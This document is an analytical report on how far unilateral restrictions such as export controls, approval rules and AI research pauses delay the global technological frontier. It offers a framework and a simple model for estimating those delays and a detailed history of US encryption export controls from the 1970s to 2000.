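# How long unilateral technology restrictions have delayed the global frontier

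## Unilateral restrictions and the three delays they can cause

A unilateral restriction is a legal limit that one country places on making, selling, exporting or researching a technology without the agreement of other countries capable of developing it. American law has limited exports of encryption software and supercomputers, and it has kept new medicines off the home market until a regulator approves them. Since 2022 it has also limited sales to China of the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone weighing such a law has to ask how much later the world would get a technology if one country restricted it alone.

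A unilateral restriction can delay the global frontier for much less time than the law stays in force. Other countries may copy the technology, take in the companies that want to work on it, or build a substitute. The law then changes who has the technology and where the work happens, but the best version in the world arrives about when it would have anyway.

In September 2026 Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The think tank Brookings held a discussion that month titled *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). Both concern which country leads, which is a separate question from how long a restriction would delay the technology worldwide. A country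 could lose its lead in a technology without slowing the technology's development much.

### Denying a follower and slowing a leader

Many of these laws concern dual-use technology. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), which contains the main American export control statute, defines an item as dual-use if it has civilian applications as well as applications related to the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. For example, a fast computer can be used to forecast weather or simulate a warhead.

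An export control limits the transfer of such items abroad, usually by requiring a license. Legally, "export" includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person even inside the United States, and "technology" includes information in intangible form. An engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a visiting foreign colleague may therefore have exported it. The statute also covers reexport, the transfer of an item from one foreign country to another.

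An approval rule instead bars a product from sale in the home market until an official body has examined it. China has such a rule for chatbots. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the search company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE-Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment.

How much a law delays the global frontier depends mostly on whether it denies technology to a follower or slows the leader. An export control stops followers from buying the leading country's technology but lets that country's engineers carry on as before. An approval rule, a limit on research or a cap on training AI models restricts the people doing the work at home. If those people are the world's best, the law directly affects the frontier.

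Cold War planners meant to keep technology from the adversary while continuing to advance their own. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, trace the policy to NATO's decision in the early 1950s to rely on better weapons rather than more of them. That strategy required both denial and continued innovation, because any technological lead erodes. The U.S. Code still pairs the two aims. Congress told the president to use controls to preserve American military superiority and, in the same chapter, to maintain American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing. An export control that slowed American research would therefore work against one of the law's own aims.

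### Target delay, home delay and frontier delay

The global frontier is the best level of a technology reached anywhere in the world at a given date. Three different delays can follow from a restriction:

- Target delay is the extra time that the country denied a technology needs to reach a given level.
- Home delay is the extra time before the technology is developed or available in the country that restricts it.
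- Frontier delay is the extra time before anyone in the world reaches the level.

A hypothetical case shows how much the three delays can differ. Country A is due to finish developing a new kind of battery in 2030, and Country B would buy it from A in 2031. Country C has its own research program and will finish in 2032 whatever A does. At the start of 2030, A's parliament bans making, selling or exporting the battery for five years. C finishes in 2032, fills its own orders first and sells to B in 2034, while A's citizens wait until 2035.

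| Law in country A | First battery anywhere | Available in A | Available in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 2030 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Five-year ban on making, selling and exporting | 2032 | 2035 | 2034 |
| Ban on exports to B only | 2030 | 2030 | 2034 |

The five-year ban produces a home delay of five years, a target delay of three and a frontier delay of two. C's program, which A's parliament does not control, limits the frontier delay.

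The last row shows an ordinary export control. B still waits three extra years, which is all the legislators wanted, but the frontier delay is zero. A tighter embargo would not change this. Even if C had joined and B had never got the battery, A's factories would still have built it in 2030. An export control can fully achieve its aim without delaying the frontier, because it does not restrict the people who are advancing the frontier.

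This is only approximately true, because an export control can affect the frontier indirectly. Lost foreign sales can reduce investment and innovation at home, as a National Academies panel stressed in *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*. Wallerstein and Snyder report that a consultant to the panel estimated the overall economic cost of controls in 1985 at about $9.3 billion, but converting such a figure into months of lost research would take much more evidence. Controls might also advance the frontier sooner, because a country that can no longer buy a technology may spend more on its own research.

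An approval rule in a country behind the frontier can also cause home delay without frontier delay. The ERNIE-Bot assessment is probably an example. American chatbots were already ahead, so the six-month wait held back Baidu and its Chinese users but had little or no effect on the global frontier.

When officials decide which emerging technologies to control, the U.S. Code requires them to consider three factors related to these delays. The first is the effect controls may have on the technology's development in the United States, which corresponds to home delay. The second is how well controls limit the technology's spread abroad, which bears on target delay. The third is how the technology is developing in foreign countries, which is one factor in frontier delay because it affects how soon someone else would develop it. The law does not require officials to estimate when the world will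 get the technology.

The technology gap between two countries can overstate the target delay. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* (Merton, 2025) cites a 1986 CIA estimate that the Soviet semiconductor industry trailed the American one by eight to nine years. The CIA judged export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management, so most of the gap might have existed without controls.

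### Frontier AI models and compute

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, able to write text, produce computer code and carry out many other tasks. Developers build it by deep learning, in which the model processes a very large body of data while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to improve its outputs. This takes enormous amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which requires specialized chips, data centers and electricity. The resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. That cost is rising quickly because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, the research group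 Epoch AI estimates. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a laboratory uses the same chips to serve customers, research stronger models and research safety, so compute used for one is not available for the others.

Compute interests governments partly because so much of it is in one country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent, including Chinese-made chips, is in China. A government can also act on compute in both of the ways described above. It can deny chips to a follower by refusing to sell them abroad, or slow the leader by capping the compute that domestic laboratories may use for research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives such a cap as an example of "pacing", which means deliberately running frontier research below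 full speed while still deploying AI.

### How a restriction loses force

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge, products or copies across borders, through published papers, changes of employer, theft or smuggling. An open-weight model is one whose parameters are published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. In October 2026 the best open-weight model had the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

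Offshoring means moving restricted work, sales or computing to a country where the restriction does not apply. The think tank CNAS (2020) cites a quantitative analysis that found multinational companies had learned to use their global supply chains to "arbitrage around" American controls on countries such as China.

Domestic substitution is when a targeted country replaces a denied import with its own product. For example, the Chinese company Huawei makes AI chips to replace those of the American company Nvidia, though Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

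These processes shorten some delays more than others. Domestic substitution shortens the target delay, and it affects the frontier only if the substitute overtakes the original. Offshoring matters most when a law slows the leader. If a laboratory moves abroad and continues its work, the law still delays its home country for the full term, but it delays the world only for as long as the move takes. OpenAI has warned that such "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. OpenAI has an interest in saying so because it would be subject to the rules, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is skeptical of the warning. Laboratories could move to avoid a law, but it is unclear how often they would.

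Diffusion requires someone ahead to copy from. Under an export control, the leader keeps producing new things for others to learn, but when the leader itself stops, a follower soon runs out of things to learn and must do more of the work alone. Gan models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, with diffusion proportional to the remaining gap. In the worked scenario, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted completely. Gan takes both figures from another group's scenario and fits the model to them, so the twelve months should not be taken as a finding. The fit implies that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion. The model gives a good reason to think that catching a stopped leader takes longer than the leader's head start, but it does not measure how much longer.

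A unilateral restriction may have little effect from the start if suppliers outside the restricting country's reach offer a comparable product, a condition known as foreign availability. The U.S. Code states that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective. Controls can also create foreign availability. Wallerstein and Snyder describe largely anecdotal evidence of "de-Americanization" in the 1980s, when foreign buyers looked for other suppliers of parts, and often of whole systems, to avoid American law.

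More often, restrictions lose only part of their effect. Intelligence sources in the 1980s estimated that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology it obtained illegally, and met only about a third of its requirements each year. The National Academies panel inferred from this fragmentary record that controls made acquisition slower and more expensive but rarely stopped it completely. The panel could not say how much these difficulties had delayed the deployment of Soviet weapons.

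### Restrictions with other purposes

Governments may restrict a technology for purposes that don't require slowing the global frontier. Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, defined export controls in 1958 as measures that reduce another country's military strength by enough to justify their cost to the country imposing them. Merton, who quotes this definition, adds that governments have also used controls as signals to influence a rival's behavior.

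Governments also use restrictions to gather intelligence. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of an American study of cryptography policy, found two main reasons for the controls on encryption: to delay the spread of strong encryption, and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. Vendors had to apply for permission to export, so officials could learn in detail what their products did. The government gains this second benefit from every application, even if a foreign rival sells an equally strong product.

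Approval rules usually aim at safety, and the delay to the public is a side effect of the examination. Proposals to slow AI seek delay for the sake of safety. Parrack argues that pacing would give American laboratories time to secure their models against espionage, and in Gan's model, safety research continues while capability research stops. Which delay matters depends on the danger. A limit meant to prevent accidents in a country's own laboratories can work through home delay alone. If the danger is a model that could do worldwide harm wherever it was built, the limit gains time only to the extent that it produces frontier delay.

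## How to estimate a delay

To estimate how long a restriction delayed the frontier, an analyst compares the date when someone first reached a given level of the technology with the date when someone would have reached it without the restriction. The first date is a matter of record once it has passed. The second is counterfactual and has to be estimated, and most of the error comes from it.

### The procedure

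The analyst starts by naming a capability, and a level of it, precisely enough that two people checking the record would agree on the date. A given score on a given test is precise enough, as is the first sale of a given drug in American pharmacies, but "advanced AI" is not. The choice of capability can change the estimate a good deal. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, found it level with the best American models at writing fast code for graphics chips, but still behind a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

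The analyst next chooses whether to estimate target delay, home delay or frontier delay. Target delay and home delay each require dates from a single country. For frontier delay, the analyst must consider every country capable of the work, both with the law in force and without it.

The next step is to choose a counterfactual that removes the restriction and nothing else, which seldom means removing all rules. American law had required a safety review of new drugs since 1938, so the right comparison for the stricter 1962 law is the older review, not a free market.

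The analyst then dates both paths by the same kind of event. Companies often finish a product well before they release it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of its model Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, about six weeks before the launch on April 7. Using the internal access date for one country's model and the launch date for another's would add about six weeks of false delay to the estimate.

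The delay is the date when the global frontier reaches a given level of technology minus the date when it would have reached that level without the restriction. It is negative if the restriction brought the technology forward. If the second date has passed and nobody has reached the level yet, the delay is at least the time since then.

The last step is to state the uncertainty as a range, and to say which part comes from the records and which from the counterfactual. Better records can narrow the first part, but the counterfactual usually depends on assumptions that no record can settle.

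### Ways to build the counterfactual

The simplest method is to take every product introduced in both of two countries, subtract one introduction date from the other, and average the differences. Medical researchers have long used this method to study the "drug lag", the late arrival of new medicines in some countries. *The drug lag issue*, a review of that research, divides it into studies of how late new drugs arrive and studies of how many arrive. Both are necessary because the average delay leaves out drugs that never reach the second country. If eight drugs arrive two years late and two never arrive, the average delay is still two years.

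Paired dates show differences in availability, but not why they exist. A company may launch first where prices are higher, regardless of the law. The method also cannot measure frontier delay. Once a product is on sale in one of the two countries, somebody has already reached that level, and the second date does not show when they would have reached it under other rules.

One method is to fit a trend to the years before the restriction, extend it, and compare it with what happened. In principle, this can capture products that nobody ever developed, but the difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed. The economist Sam Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall in new American drugs after 1962 to that year's law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that some of the shortfall could have come from a shortage of good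 research opportunities or greater caution among doctors and companies.

Adding variables to the trend does not always make the counterfactual more reliable, because the estimates can change greatly with a few more years of data. The economist Martin Baily built a statistical model to separate the effect of regulation from that of exhausted research opportunities, using data from 1954 to 1969. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years, the effect of exhausted opportunities nearly disappeared, and the implied increase in the cost of developing a drug due to regulation rose from about fourfold to more than ninefold.

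Researchers can separate a restriction's effect from outside changes by using a comparison country that experienced the same changes but not the restriction. They subtract the change in that country from the change in the restricted one. Grabowski and colleagues used Britain this way, but recognized that American rules also affected British companies that sold in the United States. Such a spillover leads researchers to underestimate the restriction's effect, because they subtract part of it along with the outside changes.

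A study can also compare fields of technology. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in fields that American restrictions affected with applications in other fields, before and after the policy. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent relative to the unaffected fields. The drop is evidence that the restrictions changed behavior, but it does not give a delay in months. A company may file fewer patents in China because it shares less knowledge there, or because it expects to sell less there.

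For export controls, a survey of foreign availability addresses the counterfactual more directly, by examining whether the buyer could have obtained a comparable product elsewhere, and if so when, in what quantity and at what price. The National Academies panel criticized a 1985 study for the Defense Department that had not done this. Experts for that study picked 79 militarily important cases from about 2,000 license applications, most of them rejected, and estimated that the goods would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years. But they assumed that refusing a license kept the technology from the Soviets, and did not check whether Soviet buyers could get it another way or make use of it. The panel pointed out that this assumption becomes less realistic with time.

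A good survey can show that a control denied very little, or that a foreign supplier had already reached the same level, but not how long a buyer without such a supplier would have needed to develop the product. If the foreign supplier entered the market because of the control, a survey taken afterward will make the control look pointless from the start, even though it may have caused some delay before the supplier appeared.

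The fifth method converts a performance gap into months. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last time the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The elapsed time is the lag, which has averaged seven months since 2023. The conversion depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points on the same index, which Epoch AI equates to four months. If the closed models had been improving half as fast, the same gap would have equaled eight months.

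This kind of lag is a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. scaling01 distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. For Kimi K3, the backward-looking gap was about five months on Epoch AI's index. Extending the Chinese trend gave a forward-looking gap of 11 months, counted from the launch of Mythos Preview, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. The choice of index mattered even more, since Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on an index weighted toward everyday usefulness.

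These conversions usefully describe the current lag, but they don't show what caused it. For a law that slows the leader, the analyst also has to estimate how fast the rival would advance while the leader stood still.

### A simple model of frontier delay

The rival's speed and lag limit the frontier delay, as simple arithmetic shows. The model is an illustration, not a finding about any real technology.

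Suppose a law stops the leading country from improving a technology for P months, after which work resumes at its old speed. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would impose such a stop on frontier AI models, including those that companies use only internally. For each level of the technology, let x be the number of months after the stop begins when the leader would have reached that level without the stop. The leader's level when the stop begins is x = 0, and the level it would have reached six months later is x = 6.

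One rival is L months behind the leader when the stop begins. It advances at a fraction s of the leader's normal speed, where s is at most 1.

With the law in force, the leader reaches level x after P + x months: it waits out the stop and then does the work. The rival has to cover L + x months' worth of the leader's normal progress at speed s, which takes (L + x)/s months. The world gets the technology at the earlier of these two dates. Without the law it would have had it after x months, so subtracting x gives:

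frontier delay = the smaller of P and (L + x)/s − x

The delay cannot exceed the second quantity, however long the pause lasts. This quantity can also be written as L/s + x(1/s − 1). The first term is the time the rival needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The second is the additional time a slower rival takes, compared with the leader, to progress beyond that level.

If L = 7, about the average lag of Chinese models, and the rival keeps up the leader's normal speed, the delay is at most 7 months at every level, even if the law lasts five years. If the rival advances at half that speed, the maximum delay is 14 months at x = 0 and 20 months at x = 6. A 12-month pause would then delay both levels by 12 months, because the leader would resume work and reach them before the rival. A 24-month pause would delay them by 14 and 20 months.

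| Rival's lag in months (L) | Rival's speed (s) | Ceiling at x = 0 | Ceiling at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 7 | 0.5 | 14 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 1 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 months | 26 months |

Export controls can raise the ceiling by increasing the rival's lag, L, or lowering its speed, s. Each extra month of lag raises the ceiling by 1/s months, or two months if the rival moves at half speed. An export control may therefore cause no frontier delay while the leader keeps working, but lengthen the delay from a later pause.

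Gan's illustrative model shows the same pattern. In the model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which represents hardware restrictions, raises that to 13.5 months. Halving the rate of diffusion, which represents better security, raises it to 14.9 months. If a control provoked the rival into investing much more, s could rise, which would lower the ceiling.

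The hardest number to estimate is s, because the formula uses the rival's speed after the leader has stopped producing anything new. A rival that has stayed seven months behind for years has matched the leader's speed, but it could copy the leader during that time, so s may be below 1. In the simplest version of Gan's model, the ratio of the catch-up time to the original lead is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u, where u is the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. The ratio is 1 for a rival that copies nothing. If copying supplies four-fifths of the rival's progress, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice the original lead, which corresponds to an average s of 0.5.

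There is little evidence on how much rivals depend on copying. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so they would plausibly slow down considerably without copying. But *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds no evidence that a stronger rival frontier predicts a stronger new model, after accounting for the developer's previous model. One would expect such a link if copying drove most progress. However, the paper's data are observational and do not identify why weaker models catch up, so the question remains open. For now, an estimate should use a range for s.

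The model also omits the possibility that, after a pause, the leader may copy a rival that has overtaken it or resume with more computing power than it had before. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader stops for 36 months while its stock of chips keeps growing. It then needs only 3.6 months to do research that would originally have taken 18. AI that surpasses human scientists in every field therefore arrives in month 39.6 instead of month 18, a delay of 21.6 months. In the formula, the leader resumes at its old speed, so the delay would be 36 months if the leader still reached that AI first.

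Other omissions could make the estimate too high or too low. A constant s doesn't account for the rival having nothing left to copy once it passes the halted leader, so it may understate the ceiling for higher levels. Engineers who move abroad during the pause would speed the rival up, but the rival might slow down if it felt less pressure to race. With several rivals, the analyst would have to calculate a date for each and use the earliest.

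### Common errors

An observed lag can be larger or smaller than the delay a restriction caused, though people often treat the two as the same. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models starts in January 2023, after the first American controls on AI chips, so it has no earlier data to compare with. The average lag was seven months, but without the controls it might have been five months, or still seven. A lag of zero can also hide a delay, because the follower might have been ahead without the restriction.

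Another error is counting inventions when the concern is use. scaling01 points out that if two countries have equally capable models, the one with a million of the latest chips can run far more copies, and run them faster, than the one with older hardware. The relevant date for economic or military strength is therefore when a country can use the technology at scale, unless a single copy could cause the harm, in which case it is when the first version works. A study of patents or laboratory demonstrations may miss both dates.

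Histories of export controls also tend to focus on famous failures, because smuggled computers are better documented, through seizures, trials and newspaper stories, than sales that never happened. The choice of cases can also favor controls. The 79 cases in the Defense Department study involved direct exports of highly sensitive items to the Soviet bloc, where, as the National Academies panel observed, few people would question the value of controls. A fairer sample would start from a list of all the restrictions adopted in some period, drawn up before anyone looked at their results.

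The hardest error to correct arises because governments don't choose their targets at random. Officials may restrict a technology because a rival is already advancing quickly in it. If that progress continues, a simple comparison with other technologies makes the restriction look useless, or even helpful to the rival. If officials pick technologies in which foreign suppliers are weak, the restriction will look more effective than it is. Comparing the rival's speed before and after the restriction helps, as does comparing the technology with others that officials considered restricting but left alone. Neither comparison fully solves the problem when the event that prompted the restriction also changed behavior directly. For example, the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, led Congress to tighten drug law in 1962, but it probably also made doctors and drug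 companies more cautious regardless of the law.

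## Encryption export controls from the 1970s to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the twentieth century, its users were almost all soldiers, diplomats and spies until the 1970s. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from IBM, to protect sensitive but unclassified information. In the same decade, academic researchers published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without agreeing on a secret key beforehand.

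From the 1970s until 2000, American intelligence agencies, which depend on reading foreign communications, used export law to slow the spread of strong encryption. How long they delayed it depends on whether one measures foreigners' knowledge of how to encrypt well, their access to good products, or ordinary people's use of those products.

### Key length and the 40-bit limit

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so an n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys until one works, so each extra bit doubles the work.

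A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested about 830,000 keys a second on a single $83,000 graphics computer, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Trying every key at that rate would take about 15 days. On average an attacker has to try only half of them, and the student found the right one in eight days. A year later someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

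| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 830,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

Even 56-bit keys gave less protection than the table suggests, because attackers could use more than one computer. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe 1998) reports that the first public search for a DES key took 78,000 computers 96 days, and that in July 1998 a custom-built machine costing $210,000 found one in 56 hours. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade.

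Even weak encryption could trouble an intelligence agency, because an interception system has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record and cannot sort messages it cannot read. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that 40-bit encryption on even a few percent of the world's traffic would have been a formidable barrier. The agencies therefore had reason to worry more about widespread use of encryption than about a few foreigners having an excellent product.

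### From munitions to ordinary exports

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to control cryptography research. It hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for comment. Export law gave the NSA more power because the State Department classed encryption as a munition and relied on the agency's advice about what to license.

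Until 1983 every encryption export needed its own license. Approval could take weeks or months, and the exporter had to name the final customer, which was hard for companies that sold through dealers. In 1969 Congress had asked officials to consider whether ordinary dual-use goods were available abroad when controlling them, but the munitions rules had no such test. Altman and McGlone explain in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that a program needed a license even if anyone abroad could already download it.

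The controls let banks get strong encryption for money transactions, and American companies could usually get licenses for their own foreign offices. No law limited what people could sell or use inside the United States. Other countries also controlled encryption exports, some of them through the allied export-control committee CoCom, but generally less strictly. The American rules were unilateral to the extent that they were stricter than those of other countries.

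In 1992 the government agreed to let companies export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits after a simple review. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Many companies then offered a weak version for export, and some also sold a strong one at home.

The Clinton administration also tried to make encryption readable by the government. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which had an 80-bit key and built-in government access, but few people wanted it. The administration then offered easier exports to companies that adopted "key recovery", in which a third party holds a spare key. In late 1996 the president moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which normally handles dual-use goods. The limits on key length then rose in stages.

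| Date | What companies could export fairly easily |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits |
| December 1996 | Keys of up to 56 bits if the company promised to develop key recovery, and any length with key recovery |
| September 1998 | Keys of up to 56 bits without that promise |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length for most buyers, after a technical review |
| July 2000 | Keys of any length for the European Union and several other countries, without waiting for the review |

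Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat largely to the internet, which created commercial demand for encryption and made software harder to contain. By 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and the administration changed the rules itself before the full House could vote.

### Algorithms spread almost freely

An encryption algorithm is a mathematical procedure that anyone with a full description can program. Foreign cryptographers could study DES from the 1970s on, and they soon produced strong ciphers of their own. In 1990 Xuejia Lai and James Massey developed IDEA, a cipher with a 128-bit key, and a Swiss company owned the rights. The US government invited replacements for DES in 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) reports that 10 of the 15 candidates came from outside the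 United States. In 2000 the government chose a cipher designed by two Belgians.

Export law covered technical information as well as products, but officials rarely enforced the rules on information, and most researchers ignored them. The State Department let the programmer Philip Karn export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which had working code printed in it, but not a disk with the same code. Foreign readers therefore had to type in the code themselves, which might take days and introduce mistakes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish a new cipher online and won twice before the government relaxed the rules. There is little sign that the law delayed cryptography as a whole, though it evidently could delay the release of one person's code.

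American algorithms were least needed by the countries that most interested American intelligence. The National Research Council reported that major powers tended to use their own encryption and that some foreign targets already had systems that were unbreakable in practice.

### The 1999 survey of foreign products

A published algorithm is of little use to most people until someone puts it in a product. The best count of foreign encryption products comes from Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University and the security company Network Associates. They started from a database that the company Trusted Information Systems had kept from April 1993 to December 1997. They posted a call for information on specialist mailing lists, checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, and spent three weeks looking for new products, mostly on the web.

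Researchers counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES, such as IDEA or Triple DES, which applies DES three times.

The survey shows that foreign buyers had many possible suppliers. It is weaker evidence that the number of products grew, because some of the 149 additions may have been older products that the earlier survey had missed. It also does not measure sales, so a program with ten users counts as much as one with a million. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

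Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products comparable to American ones on average, after Network Associates had bought or downloaded a number of them. A 1998 Commerce Department report instead found American encryption superior "on the whole". It relied on a classified survey of 28 products, and officials blacked out the analysis of foreign systems in the public copies. Wolfe, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, replied that nationality gives nobody an advantage in mathematics and pointed to IDEA as proof. This answers the claim about algorithms, but foreign products could still have been worse, because careless programming can make a product insecure even if its cipher is strong.

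The National Research Council's committee read the brochures and manuals of foreign products, but did not test the products, and found plenty of carelessness. One British program accepted a key of a single character. An Israeli one let users set the minimum key length to zero and came with a vendor-supplied "super-password". But the committee had no reason to think that American security products were better on average. It cited an amateur reviewer who needed less than two hours to open the "protected" files of four of eight popular American programs.

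American companies had a much clearer lead in integrated products, which are programs such as browsers and word processors with encryption built in. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. Most of the foreign products in the surveys were separate security programs, which people had to find, install and remember to use. The National Research Council thought this made them less of a threat to intelligence gathering.

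Web browsers give the best dates for estimating the delay. By February 1996 Americans could buy a version of Netscape Navigator with 128-bit encryption, while the version for foreigners had 40-bit encryption. On March 31, 1998, Netscape published its browser's source code without the encryption routines, so the export controls did not apply. Nine Australian and three British developers formed a group to put strong encryption back, and according to Wolfe they had a version ready in 15 hours. American companies could not freely export strong browsers until January 2000. Foreigners waited at least two years for a strong browser, or about four if they wanted the official one.

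Some European banks got strong encryption before the United States relaxed its controls. The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, sold banks software that raised a browser's encryption from 40 bits to 128 bits during a session. By 1999 Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking, and a committee advising the US government blamed the controls for this.

### PGP, offshoring and foreign-written code

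Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, is an email encryption program that the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released in 1991. He meant it to circulate free on disks and stated that nobody should use or download it outside the United States. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, where users abroad could copy it. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Later versions used the Swiss cipher IDEA, so the rules restricted the export of a program built partly on foreign technology.

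Federal authorities were investigating Zimmermann by 1993 and closed the case in January 1996 without filing charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not challenge the publication. The controls delayed PGP by months at most for anyone willing to install a separate program.

The National Research Council nevertheless thought the investigation made some sense from the government's point of view, because two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not harm national security but 20 million might. PGP became one of the most widely used programs for secure email, but secure email remained rare.

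Companies could also get around the controls legally by doing the work abroad. Hoffman and colleagues report that the American companies PGP, RSA and Sun Microsystems bought foreign expertise and kept it overseas, where looser rules applied to shipping products. In 1996 RSA announced a partnership with the Chinese government to pay for government scientists to develop new encryption software. An American company could also sell a program without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which would add the encryption and sell the result.

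These cases don't prove that offshoring was common. Most large software companies stayed in the United States and sold products with weaker encryption. Moving a few cryptographers abroad was cheap, but their code still had to go into programs that Americans had written and that were subject to American law.

The controls also encouraged foreign competitors. The Estonian company Cybernetica advertised that its keys had no "political" length limits, and in 1999 an Indian agency said it might require the country's financial institutions to buy Indian security software. The State Department once delayed an American bank's request to send encryption to its branch in China, because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss company won the contract. Such losses could have slowed American research, but the National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a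 factor of 100, so nobody can estimate any resulting delay.

### Why encryption was rare even at home

Diffie and Landau argue that the controls greatly reduced the use of encryption in the United States as well as abroad. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales in other countries, so it needed a product it could export. It could not simply add strong encryption for American customers at the end, because engineers have to design security into a product from the start. Making two versions cost more, the versions had to work with each other, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker one. Many companies avoided these problems by selling everyone the weak version.

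If this is right, the encryption rules, unlike ordinary export controls, also weakened the encryption Americans used. They could therefore delay when strong encryption became common anywhere in the world.

There is good evidence that export controls weakened the encryption Americans used. Netscape let people download its browser, but because foreigners could download it too, that version had weak encryption. Americans could buy a boxed version with strong encryption, but far more of them downloaded the weak one. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which Americans could replace if they knew to. Even the FBI, which wanted limits on encryption, told the National Research Council that the controls had quite possibly held back domestic sales of encryption products.

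Diffie and Landau go further, and conclude that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent wide use of encryption and succeeded for forty of them. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, which had to comply with the rules, so they knew the subject well but also had a side in the dispute.

The forty years are hard to accept as a measure of delay, because few civilians wanted encryption for much of that time. Americans were free to use algorithms stronger than DES within the United States, and many were well known, but the National Research Council observed that only DES came even remotely close to common use. The Council's committee thought that the controls and a lack of interest in security were probably both to blame. Diffie and Landau also acknowledge that companies would have paid to make a separate American version of their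 products if domestic demand had been strong enough.

Experts disagreed about whether better products would have created demand for encryption, because nobody can observe the market that might have formed without the controls. People did not ask for fax machines until the machines were cheap and common, and the committee thought that encryption might be similar. If so, the controls could have prevented a market from forming in the 1980s and would be partly responsible for the weak demand.

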